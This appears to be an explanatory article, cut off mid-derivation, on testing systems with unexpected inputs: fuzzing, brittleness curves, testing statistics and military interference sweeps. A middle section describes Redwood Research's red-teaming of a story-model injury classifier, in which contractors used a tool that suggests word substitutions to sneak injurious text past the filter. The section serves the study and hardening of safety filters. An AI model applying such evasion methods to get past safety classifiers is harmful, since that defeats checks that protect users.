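# Testing systems with unexpected inputs to expose brittleness, in cybersecurity and AI evaluation

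## Unexpected inputs, perturbation and brittleness

Testing with unexpected inputs means deliberately giving a program, device or AI model inputs that its designers did not plan for, to see whether it still works. Software engineers use streams of random characters, a practice they call fuzzing. Radio engineers use interfering signals, and AI developers use noisy images, reworded questions and people who play the part of an attacker. The aim is to find and repair weaknesses before an accident exposes them or an attacker exploits them.

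Fuzzing owes its name to a thunderstorm in the autumn of 1988. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from his apartment in Madison over a telephone line to the Unix system in his office. Rain put noise on the line, and because modems of that time did not correct errors, the noise inserted stray characters into his commands. Miller (2008), in his *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, recalled racing to finish each command before the noise overwhelmed it. He was used to the noise, but it surprised him that it seemed to crash ordinary programs in daily use. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter that Miller co-wrote, mentions text editors, word processors and network utilities. He assigned the problem to his graduate students as a project, and their results appeared in 1990. The practice is older than the name. Weinberg (2017), in *fuzz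 testing and fuzz history*, remembered that programmers in the 1950s routinely fed their programs punch cards from the trash.

Each program that read Miller's garbled lines was a system under test, meaning the program, device, model or agent to which a tester gives inputs. Its expected inputs were the commands and text its programmers had in mind, at the frequencies found in ordinary use. An unexpected input lies outside the expected ones or at their edge, such as a command with a burst of junk in the middle. Testers can't expect a program to do anything useful with junk, so in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) required only that it not crash, and they accepted a terse error message.

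### Four kinds of unexpected input

Malformed input violates the format or range that a system's designers specified. *Robustness of software* (Ladkin, 2020) gives the example of a hospital database of patients' temperatures that receives a value of −30 °C, or text instead of a number. A hypothetical AI equivalent is an agent that requests a train timetable from a website and receives a file that cuts off halfway. Mistaken input can still be well formed. If a nurse measures 38 °C but types 36, format and range checks will not catch the error because 36 is well within the permitted range.

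Other unexpected inputs are valid but rare. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control. NATS (2023) traced the failure to two waypoints outside British airspace that had the same name. According to an interim review reported by About Manchester, the waypoints were Devil's Lake and Deauville, both coded DVL, and the plan caused both the main and back-up systems to fail. The outage affected more than 700,000 passengers. The software had already handled over 15 million flight plans, as The Stack noted. For AI, RCK Consulting's *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* gives the example of language-processing algorithms that can understand a person from New York City but not some other speakers. Those speakers are making no error, but the algorithms' developers considered too few people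 like them.

Miller's line noise is the standard software example of an input corrupted by its surroundings. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) imitate this damage for neural networks by adding random noise to images of digits, so that a 7 becomes harder and harder to make out.

Finally, an adversary can choose the input. The Internet worm of 1988 spread from machine to machine partly by exploiting a flaw in a small utility called finger, and Miller and colleagues found that one of the crashes in their own tests came from the same careless programming practice. In AI, the best-known case is the adversarial example, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes as a carefully perturbed input that makes a neural network assign the wrong class.

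The kinds of unexpected input overlap, since an attacker may send something malformed or rare. The origin of an input still matters, because rarity protects a system only against inputs that arise by chance. If one flight plan in 15 million would trigger a flaw, the risk per flight is small when the plans arise by chance. But someone who knows of the flaw and can file a plan can trigger it deliberately, however rare such plans are.

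### Performance as a curve

A perturbation is a controlled change, of known kind and size, to an input or to the system's surroundings. For example, Levene and Harris add noise drawn from a normal distribution and raise its standard deviation from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, recording the network's error at each step. This produces a curve with the size of the perturbation on the horizontal axis and performance (or error) on the vertical axis. The storm over Madison was not a perturbation in this sense, because nobody set or measured the level of the noise.

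For a system that sorts inputs into classes, Scionis and colleagues define such a curve exactly. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the system's answer on input x wrong, with d(x) = 0 if the answer is wrong already. For a test set of n inputs, performance at perturbation size ε is then

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / n.

At ε = 0, the curve shows ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, the curve steps down each time ε passes another input's breaking point. This curve uses the most damaging perturbation of each size. When testers use random noise, they plot average performance at each noise level instead.

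Brittleness is a sharp loss of correct function after a small departure from expected inputs, which appears as a steep drop in this curve. In terms of the formula, a system is brittle if a large share of its inputs have breaking points close together at small ε. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis*, took the word from materials science and defined brittle behaviour as a sudden and steep decline in performance as the state of a system changes. They compared the curve of a high-performing but brittle system with that of a weaker system that declines more gently, and called systems without brittle behaviour ductile, like a metal that bends before it breaks.

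Two hypothetical systems show why the shape matters. Both read serial numbers from photographs of crates, and the perturbation is the tilt of the camera. The example treats the percentages as true rates, with no sampling error.

| Tilt of the camera | Slope: numbers read correctly | Cliff: numbers read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95% | 95% |
| 2° | 93% | 94% |
| 4° | 91% | 52% |
| 6° | 88% | 31% |
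| 8° | 85% | 27% |
| 10° | 82% | 25% |

If the expected inputs are photographs from a level camera, Slope and Cliff both score 95% on an ordinary test. The test measures only the leftmost point on each curve, and any number of curves could start from that point. Testing on a million level photographs would make the 95% figure more precise but would provide no information about the rest of the curve.

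Slope and Cliff can get the same average score even when the test set includes some tilted photographs, as real test sets may. Suppose 60% of the photographs are level, 39% have a tilt of two degrees and 1% have a tilt of four. Slope then scores 0.60 × 95 + 0.39 × 93 + 0.01 × 91 = 94.18%. Cliff scores 0.60 × 95 + 0.39 × 94 + 0.01 × 52, which is also 94.18%. Cliff's one-point lead on the common small tilt exactly offsets its 39-point deficit on the rare larger one. Because unexpected inputs are infrequent by definition, an average weighted by frequency hides a collapse on them.

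Testing under only one perturbed condition is also not enough, because systems may rank differently under another. A widely used benchmark ranks image classifiers at a single perturbation size. When Scionis and colleagues varied the size, nearly every model's rank changed, and 17 of those trained on one standard set of small images moved by at least five positions under one way of measuring size. The way of measuring matters too, because a model that withstands slight changes spread over a whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. So a claim of robustness, meaning continued correct function, must specify the perturbations for which it holds.

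Whether a change counts as small is partly a matter of judgement. A four-degree tilt in a camera is small if the camera's bracket can slip that far in a week, but large if someone would have to bend the bracket with a hammer.

### Unreliability, inability and slow recovery

A system can also be unreliable, meaning that it fails at random even on ordinary inputs. A score of 95% does not distinguish random errors from repeatable ones. Slope might misread the same fifty of every thousand level photographs each time, or it might misread any photograph in one run out of twenty. Running the same input several times shows which is happening. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency from robustness in AI agents. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when run several times in identical conditions, and robustness is whether it degrades gracefully or fails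 abruptly when conditions change. The paper counts both as parts of reliability, a broader use of the word than the one here. Brittle failures are often perfectly repeatable, and Cliff, for example, can fail on the same photograph at four degrees every time.

A system that reads 30% of serial numbers from a level camera and 29% from a tilted one has a nearly flat curve and is not brittle, but it reads serial numbers poorly even from the level camera. Levene and Harris therefore first check that their networks perform about as well as comparable ones in the literature, since a measure of robustness is of little use for a model that does not work to begin with. With language models, brittleness and lack of ability are easy to confuse, because a wrong answer may come from a hard question or from an unlucky wording of an easy one. *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for testing such models, separates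 the two problems by changing the wording while keeping the meaning. Scores on widely used benchmarks fell by up to about 21%.

The curve has no time axis, so it doesn't show how quickly a system recovers after a disturbance. That speed is one common sense of "resilience", which Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* lists as "rebound". The NATS failure involved both brittleness and slow recovery. One flight plan brought down the main system and its back-up. The engineer on call then needed ninety minutes to reach headquarters and restart the computer, as About Manchester reported. An engineer on site would have shortened the outage without making the software any less brittle.

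### Robustness in the standards, brittleness in Woods

Software engineering has had an official definition of robustness since at least 1990, when the glossary of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defined it as the degree to which a system or component "can function correctly in the presence ...". Ladkin notes that an international standard of 2017 kept this wording, and points out that it makes robustness a matter of degree. It therefore makes more sense to ask how robust a system is than whether it is robust. He also thinks the part about environmental conditions has little application to software, because a program's logic does not change with conditions such as temperature.

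The remaining part of the definition, invalid inputs, is narrower than a tester needs. Designers decide what counts as invalid. In Ladkin's hospital example, a reading of 34 °C is invalid if they set the permitted range at 35 to 38, and valid if they set it at 33 to 40. Programmers can guarantee that software will recognise every value outside its range and respond in an orderly way, and Ladkin calls such software perfectly robust in the standard's sense. The guarantee does not cover legitimate inputs such as the DVL flight plan, and it is even less useful for an image classifier, because almost any grid of pixels is a permissible input.

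David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, bases his account of brittleness on organisations and the machines they use, in settings such as hospitals, space flight and power grids. In resilience engineering, the field he helped to shape, brittleness is a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past the boundaries of what it can handle. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness, whereas others use the word to mean rebound. Woods coined "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch at the boundary when a surprise comes. His description of brittleness agrees with the performance curve, but he also argues that the boundary moves, that nobody knows exactly where it lies, and that the events that cross it are surprises to the designers' whole model of the world, not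 just improbable values of something they already measure. If he is right, a performance curve covers only the perturbations that someone thought to put on its axis.

Woods also claims that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. He argues that operators notice trouble coming and quietly work around it, which makes a system's record look better than the system is. *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* applies this explanation to autonomous machines. The evidence comes from case studies rather than measurements, so "generally" is a strong word. The explanation is still plausible, and it gives a reason to distrust a good service record as evidence of robustness, just as one would distrust a good test score.

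### The Air Force targeting algorithm

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target-recognition program. He said the program had performed well under ideal conditions. It first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor with an oblique view. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

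The evidence for this stock example of brittle AI is thin, because it comes from an official's remark and not a published trial. Simpson's account as reported includes neither the number of images nor a measured accuracy at the oblique angle. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from it which change hurt performance, or whether performance would have fallen gradually or suddenly between the two angles. The account is therefore consistent with a curve like Cliff's but does not establish one.

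The 90% in the headline was the program's own estimate of its accuracy on data where it was right about a quarter of the time, not its accuracy before the change. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and he blamed the training data. An operator who relied on the confidence figure would have had no warning that the program had stopped working.

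## What a failed test proves and what a passed test does not

The argument for testing with unexpected inputs is that designers test a system on the inputs they thought of, so failures are concentrated among the inputs they did not think of. Accidents and adversaries eventually produce those inputs, so a tester who tries them first will find the failures with less damage than waiting would cause. All four claims are open to objections, which weaken the argument somewhat but do not defeat it.

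### Categories and random inputs

Careful designers can argue that they test more than what comes to mind. Many use partition testing, which divides all possible inputs into categories and tries at least one from each. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) point out that the categories can come from the specification, the code, the program's development history or even a programmer's suspicions and fears. Crossing the categories produces combinations that nobody considered during development. For example, if the designers of a crate reader have one category for tilted photographs and another for wet labels, the method calls for a tilted photograph of a wet label, even if nobody had imagined one.

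The method works perfectly only if the inputs in each category all succeed or all fail. Real categories usually mix the two, so the system may read the wet label in the test correctly but misread the next one in the warehouse. After a fault appears, someone can always say that a finer category would have caught it. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target where the arrow landed. Until testers know about a fault, they don't know which category would expose it.

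Random testing takes much less imagination than testing by category, because a machine draws the inputs by chance. It had a poor reputation because it makes almost no use of what testers know about the program. Hamlet and Taylor recount that Duran and Ntafos challenged this view in 1984 by comparing the two methods in a mathematical model. The two methods came out almost equally good, even under assumptions that seemed to favour testing by category.

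For example, suppose a program fails on 1% of its inputs, the inputs fall into 100 categories of equal size, and the tester can run 100 tests. Random tests then find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the tester instead runs one test per category, the chance of finding a failure depends on how the failing inputs are spread across the categories.

| Failing inputs | Chance of a failure in 100 random tests | Chance with one test per category |
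|---|---|---|
| 1% of every category | 63% | 63% |
| 10% of each of ten categories | 63% | 65% |
| 50% of each of two categories | 63% | 75% |
| All of one category | 63% | 100% |

Categories have a large advantage only when testers happen to draw one closely around the fault. Hamlet and Taylor similarly concluded that partition testing is most valuable when testers base narrow categories on failures they have reason to expect. Badly sized categories can make testing worse. If one category contains 90% of the inputs and all the failures, a single test there finds a failure only about 1% of the time. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) reports that later studies focused on proportional partition testing, which gives larger categories more tests.

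In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) summed up the dispute by calling random testing a surprisingly good competitor to testing by category, but seldom better. Theorists can construct cases where categories expose failures much more often, but nobody knew how common such cases were in practice. It makes sense for a tester with a specific worry to build a category around it, and random testing takes little effort where nobody has a specific worry.

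### Strange inputs that never occur in use

Developers fix the failures their own tests expose, so the remaining failures are likely to be among inputs the designers overlooked. Hamlet and Taylor also report that the most common programming mistake is missing logic, where a program has no code for a case it should handle.

However, untested inputs usually far outnumber tested ones, and the remaining failures could be so sparse that searching for them would be hopeless. Whether they are is an empirical question, and for a long time the evidence was weak. Frankl and colleagues wrote in 1998 that people believed methods of hunting for defects to be effective "without any real proof". Miller's experience in the thunderstorm is some evidence that failures can be dense, since ordinary static was enough to crash programs in daily use.

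A more serious objection is that many strange inputs never occur in use. Frankl and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for defects, from operational testing, which draws inputs at the frequencies expected in ordinary use. Debug testing may uncover many failures that would almost never happen in operation, and developers then waste effort repairing them. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first.

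Suppose a program has 51 faults. One causes a failure on one in 1,000 ordinary inputs, and each of the other fifty causes a failure on one in 10 billion. If a tester finds all fifty rare faults by using strange inputs and developers repair them, the failure rate in ordinary use falls from 0.1000005% to 0.1%. A few thousand ordinary inputs would probably have exposed the remaining fault, which causes nearly all the failures.

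The developers of Cleanroom, a mathematically rigorous method for writing software, followed this objection to its conclusion and generally skipped debug testing. Frankl and colleagues report that experienced developers of software such as flight controls found the idea profoundly disturbing.

Failures differ in the harm they do, but Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis measures a bug's importance only by how often it causes a failure. Hamlet and Taylor, who otherwise criticize partition testing, argue that it is the only way to test for catastrophic failures, because these may be so rare that people discover them in use only when it is too late.

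Scale also matters, because if the program with 51 faults processes a billion files a day, the fifty rare faults together cause about five failures a day. Designers may also be wrong about which inputs will occur. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) notes that it is notoriously hard to estimate how people will use a program in the field.

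An adversary weakens the objection most, because it then no longer matters how often an input occurs in ordinary use. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on the statistics of fuzzing, opens with WannaCry, malicious software that forced hospitals to shut down. It exploited a flaw in Windows to encrypt people's data and demand a ransom.

The objection still holds for harmless failures in a program that few people use and nobody attacks. It is also a good reason to sort failures by likely harm before spending money on repairs.

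### The cost of waiting

Waiting for failures to appear after release leaves the testing to users. To find failures before release without seeking out inputs likely to cause them, a tester has to sample ordinary inputs and check every result. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) shows how much work that can take. It describes a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built for a story-writing language model. The model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scored the result and blocked it if the new sentence seemed to describe an injury to a character. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

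Redwood first estimated the failure rate on ordinary stories at 0.003%. At that rate, people would have to label about 30,000 examples to find one failure, which would cost about $10,000. Redwood also paid contractors to try to fool the classifier, using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. They found a failure about every 13 minutes, at about $8 each, so deliberate search seemed about a thousand times cheaper.

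A reader objected that this was not a like-for-like comparison. The contractors were looking for failures on purpose, which random sampling does not do, and they also had a tool. Redwood then timed contractors without the tool, who took 20 minutes on average. It also timed attacks on a version of the classifier that it had trained on earlier failures, and these took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. Redwood summarised the tool's speed-up as about 2x, though the averages work out at 1.5x and 1.7x. At the same hourly rate, a failure found without the tool would cost about $12, which is still some 800 times less than $10,000, so nearly all of the saving came from looking for failures on purpose.

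Even this comparison has problems. The examples contractors found tended to be borderline, and contractors could write sentences that the story model was unlikely to produce. The tool also accepted any example with an injury score below 0.05, while the classifier behind the 0.003% figure blocked anything above about 0.002. If the timing experiment used the looser limit, the stricter one would have blocked some of the examples contractors found. The stricter limit was not safe either, because a Redwood researcher later used the tool to write a blatantly injurious passage that scored 0.001 in around 40 minutes.

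Random sampling also couldn't distinguish between versions of the classifier. Of 100,033 random examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and each of the four versions missed two or three of those. But contractors using the tool took twice as long to fool the last version as the first. Redwood had hoped for a classifier that never failed, and later said its first announcement had been too positive. The classifier was small even for 2022, so the exact times are only of historical interest.

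Deliberate search has this advantage only when failures are rare among ordinary inputs. At Redwood's prices, $8 paid for about 24 labels. If a system fails on one ordinary input in twenty, labeling 24 such inputs will probably reveal a failure.

### One failure against many passes

A single failed test disproves the claim that a program handles every input correctly. Passed tests can prove it only if they cover every possible input. As Böhme recalls, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

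A failed test proves something only if the output is actually wrong, and judging that requires a standard of correctness. Under the formal definition in Frankl and colleagues' paper, a program may do anything, even run forever, on an input its specification does not cover. If a text editor's specification does not mention line noise, a crash on line noise is not a failure under that definition. Testers who use junk input therefore need a rule of their own, such as Miller's rule that a program must not crash.

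Even a genuine failure does not identify the fault. Programmers can usually fix a failure in many different ways, and Frankl and colleagues point out that two debugging teams with the same program might identify different sets of faults. So instead of faults, they refer to failure regions. A failure region is the set of failing inputs that a particular change fixes. One failed test shows that a failure region exists but not how large it is. If a system's answers vary from run to run, as a language model's often do, one failure proves only that the chance of failure on that input is above zero.

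### The rule of three

Passed tests do provide evidence, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from some source, and each has a chance p of making the system fail. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound on p, the tester finds the value at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

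When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent tests all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For n = 3,000, the bound is one failure per 1,000 inputs. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of runs of 3,000 tests would finish without a failure. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could well be zero.

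A bound of one failure per 1,000 inputs would still allow a service that handles a million requests a day to fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs three million passes and no failures. Hamlet and Taylor argue that people's intuitions about testing go wrong because they don't realize how many tests high confidence requires.

The tests also have to be independent. If the tester of a crate reader uses 3,000 frames from one video of the same crate, the evidence is far weaker than the formula implies. After repairing a failure, developers need a fresh sample to claim the bound, because they have adjusted the program to the original 3,000 inputs.

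The most important limit is that a test estimates the failure rate only for the source its inputs came from, and another source can have a very different rate. Suppose the crate reader misreads any label with a certain sticker, and one ordinary photograph in 10 million shows that sticker. A sample of 3,000 ordinary photographs will contain no stickers 99.97% of the time. The tester will then report a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, which is true for ordinary photographs. But a thief who knows about the sticker can put it on every crate he wants to misdirect, and the reader will misread them all.

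An adversary needs only one input in F that he can find and use. The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often ordinary inputs fall in F, but it provides no evidence that F is empty and does not measure how hard its members are to find. Tests with strange inputs are also limited. If 3,000 random inputs from a fuzzer cause no failure, the bound applies only to inputs from that fuzzer, not to ordinary use or to inputs an attacker chooses. For the same reason, passing a test with random noise does not show that a system can withstand noise an adversary has chosen.

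Hamlet and Taylor distinguish testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence. Unusual inputs are suited to finding failures, but only inputs that mimic typical use can justify confidence in everyday performance.

### The chance of seeing something new

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and the absence of failures. Suppose two programs each process a million fuzzed inputs without crashing. One has repeated the same few behaviours since the first minute, while the other still shows new behaviour every few seconds. The rule gives both the same bound, although testers have explored the second program less thoroughly.

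The Good-Turing estimate makes use of this difference. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is approximately

f₁ / n.

Suppose a tester runs 20 inputs through a program. Behaviour A occurs nine times, B six times, C three times, and D and E once each. Two behaviours have occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is 2/20, or 10%.

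This works because the next test is in much the same position as any one of the 20 tests would be for someone who had seen only the other 19. Only the D test and the E test would have shown that person new behaviour, so 2 of the 20 tests would have been surprises.

Böhme brought this estimate to fuzzing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. He treats each test input as a sampled animal. Its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it crashes. He ran the popular fuzzer AFL on a software library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the program had not crashed, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred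 exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

A new crash counts as a new path, so a new path is at least as likely as a new crash. The estimated chance of a new path was also more useful than the time since the last discovery, which AFL already displayed. At the 12-hour mark, AFL had found its latest new path about 18 minutes earlier, but at the 24-hour mark, it had found one only 31 seconds earlier. Someone watching only that time might have concluded that discoveries were speeding up, although they had become about ten times rarer.

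Böhme presents this as an answer to Dijkstra, arguing that testing can show that bugs are absent with a certain likelihood. That claim is too strong if it means the likelihood that the program has no bugs. The calculation is about the next input from the same fuzzer, and Böhme says the statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A program could therefore receive an excellent score despite having a serious flaw that AFL can never reach.

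*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the estimate can also be too high when testers count individual blocks of code instead of whole paths. In its illustration, the 100th test enters a previously unvisited part of the program, and the number of blocks visited exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that visited at least one such block, which gives three tests out of 100, or 3%. In experiments on real programs, their method had about a fifth of the usual error.

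The estimate can instead be too low for fuzzers that use coverage feedback from earlier inputs to choose new ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that these fuzzers become more likely to find a particular error over time, so past tests are a poor guide to future ones. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier research which found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk when fuzzers work this way.

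Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to people using a trial release. They treat each user's encounter with a bug as a test, so f₁/n estimates the chance that the next encounter will involve an undiscovered bug. The estimate is conservative only on average, although they describe it as a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, it averaged 29.3%, against a true average of 27.7%, but it fell below the true value in 47% of individual runs. The method also needs a record of every encounter. Public bug lists won't work because people usually report a bug only once, however many users have run into it, so almost every bug looks as if it has occurred exactly once.

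## Frequency sweeps and jamming in military radio

Software testers can usually try only a sample of the possible inputs, but engineers who test military electronics against radio interference can be more systematic. Steady radio tones differ only in frequency and strength, so the engineers can fix the strength and work through the frequencies in order.

In the United States, the rules for these tests are in MIL-STD-461H, the Department of Defense's *Requirements for the Control of Electromagnetic Interference Characteristics of Subsystems and Equipment*. The standard limits the interference a device may emit and sets the interference it must withstand, and only the second requirement involves unexpected inputs. It was released on 17 April 2026 and replaced 461G, from December 2015. According to In Compliance Magazine's *MIL-STD-461H*, it applies to programs that began after its release.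 Interference Technology's *What's New in MIL-STD-461H* found no sweeping technical changes and advised engineers to keep their old copies, since procurement will take time to adopt the new edition.

### The sweep and the threshold

Testers usually work in a shielded room, which keeps outside signals from reaching the device and the test signal from reaching other electronics. AI testers may also need to contain their tests. The device must run in its most susceptible operating mode. If it has several modes, testers must try enough of them to exercise all the circuitry and record why they chose those modes. A frequency-hopping radio, which keeps switching channels, must hop over at least 30% of its possible frequencies, divided equally among the low, middle and high parts of its range.

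During the test, a tester watches the device's displays, listens to its audio and reads the results of its built-in self-tests. The tester may also install monitoring circuits in the device, but only if they don't affect the test results.

A signal generator then steps through the whole band and stays at each frequency for at least three seconds. A circuit may react to interference immediately, while the needle on a meter takes a moment to move. A processor may read a sensor only at intervals, so the interference must still be present at the next reading. If a device takes longer than three seconds to respond, the generator must stay at each frequency longer.

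Each step is a percentage of the current frequency. The table gives the largest steps the Department of Defense allows, the resulting number of steps and shortest possible time, and the laboratory times the department's appendix reports.

| Frequency range | Largest step | Approximate number of steps | Shortest time | Laboratory time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Hz to 1 MHz | 5% | 210 | 11 min | 20 min |
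| 1 MHz to 30 MHz | 1% | 340 | 17 min | 25 min |
| 30 MHz to 1 GHz | 0.5% | 700 | 35 min | 54 min |
| 1 GHz to 40 GHz | 0.25% | 1,480 | 74 min | 122 min |

For the third row, the frequency after n steps is 30 × 1.005ⁿ MHz. The sweep reaches 1 GHz, or 1,000 MHz, when

1.005ⁿ = 1,000/30

n = ln(33.3)/ln(1.005) ≈ 703.

At three seconds each, 703 steps take just over 35 minutes. The laboratory needed longer because the test signal also had to settle at the right level after each step. If every step were as small in megahertz as the first, the sweep would need almost 6,500 steps and take more than five hours.

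When the device malfunctions, the tester measures its threshold of susceptibility, the lowest level of interference that causes the malfunction. Suppose a device must withstand a field of 10 volts per metre. The tester applies 12, because testers usually go somewhat above the limit to be sure of reaching it, and at 150 MHz the display freezes. The tester lowers the signal until the display recovers, at 7 volts per metre, and then lowers it by another 6 decibels, which halves the field to 3.5. The tester then raises the signal gradually until the display freezes again, at 11 volts per metre. This threshold is above the required 10, so the device passes.

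Some testers used to record the level at which a device recovered, so they would have written down 7 and failed the same device. The two levels differ because of hysteresis, meaning a device's behaviour depends on what has just happened to it as well as on the present signal. A display that has already frozen may stay frozen in a field too weak to freeze a working one.

Above 1 GHz, the procedure has an extra stage before the further 6-decibel reduction. The sweep has shown roughly where the device is weak, so the tester retunes the signal by hand around the failing frequency, halving the step each time, to find the frequency at which the weakest signal causes the fault.

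Equipment is supposed to work at every level up to the limit, but a sweep only at the limit can miss faults at lower levels. The Department of Defense reports documented cases of equipment that withstood the full limit but malfunctioned in a weaker field at the same frequency. Some of it had automatic gain control, which adjusts a receiver's amplification to the strength of the incoming signal. The performance curve that Scionis and colleagues defined can never rise as perturbations grow, because it counts the most damaging perturbation up to each size. Passing a test at only one exact size does not show that a system can handle smaller perturbations.

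### From single tones to any signal

A sweep is most informative when the system is linear. In a linear system, the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each alone, and doubling a signal doubles the response. If the system's properties also stay the same over time, a pure tone comes out at the same frequency, with only its strength and timing changed.

Engineers can write any practical signal as a sum of pure tones:

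x(t) = a₁ cos(2πf₁t + φ₁) + a₂ cos(2πf₂t + φ₂) + …

Here each a is the strength of a tone, each f its frequency and each φ its starting point in the cycle. An engineer who knows how a linear system changes each tone can add up the separate responses to calculate its response to a whole signal, whether that is a voice, a radar pulse or a signal that nobody has transmitted yet. If a cable picks up 2 millivolts from one tone and 5 millivolts from another, for example, the two voltages add together when both tones are present, and the total never exceeds 7 millivolts.

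A sweep tests only about 700 frequencies between 30 MHz and 1 GHz, so the engineer also relies on the physics of resonance for reason to believe that the device doesn't respond much more strongly between them. Cables, filters and metal cases respond most strongly around certain frequencies. Engineers measure the sharpness of a resonance by its quality factor, Q, which is its central frequency divided by its width. In the Department of Defense's example, a device responds to 1 volt at 1 MHz but needs 1.414 volts at 0.95 and 1.05 MHz, so the resonance is 0.1 MHz wide and Q is 10.

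The standard's appendix explains that each step should be half the width of the sharpest resonance the engineers expect. A resonance with a Q of 100 has a width of 1% of its frequency, which gives the 0.5% step used between 30 MHz and 1 GHz. At least one test frequency will then fall inside any resonance that is no sharper than expected.

This reasoning is less secure above 1 GHz. By the half-width rule, a 0.25% step suits a Q of 200, but the appendix mentions assumed values as high as 1,000. At 2 GHz, a resonance with a Q of 1,000 is 2 MHz wide and the steps are 5 MHz apart, so a sweep could miss it. The tuned circuits inside radios can be even sharper, with a Q of 10,000 in one of the appendix's examples. The Department of Defense treats these circuits as a special case and tells testers to take smaller steps for unusually sharp designs, which helps only if someone knows which designs those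 are.

Real equipment is also only partly linear. Interference enters through cables and gaps in the case, where its path is almost linear, but the circuits it then reaches are nonlinear. They can detect the signal's modulation, the pattern in which its strength changes, and respond to it. Many devices that work normally under a steady tone malfunction when the tone is modulated, so in the main tests of radio fields and cables the generator switches the tone on and off 1,000 times a second.

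An early edition, MIL-STD-461A, required testers to use whichever modulation was worst for the device. According to the current appendix, the worst modulation was usually unknown. The fixed pattern is a compromise that is severe, easy to repeat and similar to many real signals. A sweep therefore shows only at which frequencies interference with that pattern causes trouble. An engineer could conclude more from a sweep if the system were fully linear.

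### Faults that need two tones

Suppose a receiver's output is x + cx³, where x is the input and c is a small number. A single tone at 100 MHz then produces output at 100 and 300 MHz, and one at 101 MHz produces output at 101 and 303 MHz. Neither tone alone produces output at 99 MHz.

With both tones present, x is cos A + cos B, where A stands for the 100 MHz tone and B for the 101 MHz tone. Cubing this sum gives, among other terms,

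3 cos²A cos B = (3/2) cos B + (3/4) cos(2A − B) + (3/4) cos(2A + B).

The 2A − B term is at 2 × 100 − 101 = 99 MHz, and the 2B − A term is at 2 × 101 − 100 = 102 MHz. A receiver tuned to 99 MHz will pick up a false signal even though nobody is transmitting on that frequency. A filter on that channel can't remove the false signal without also removing any real one.

Engineers call this intermodulation. The false signal comes from multiplying one tone by itself and then by the other, so doubling the strength of both tones makes it eight times as strong. Tests with weak tones therefore reveal little about the effect of strong ones. Older editions of the standard required receivers to work normally despite two interfering signals, each 66 decibels (about four million times in power) above the level needed for a standard output.

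Trying every pair of frequencies would take far too long. With 700 frequencies there are 244,650 pairs, and at three seconds each they would take eight and a half days. All the sets of three would take more than five years. The Department of Defense's guidance avoids this by using the relation

f₀ = 2f₁ − f₂,

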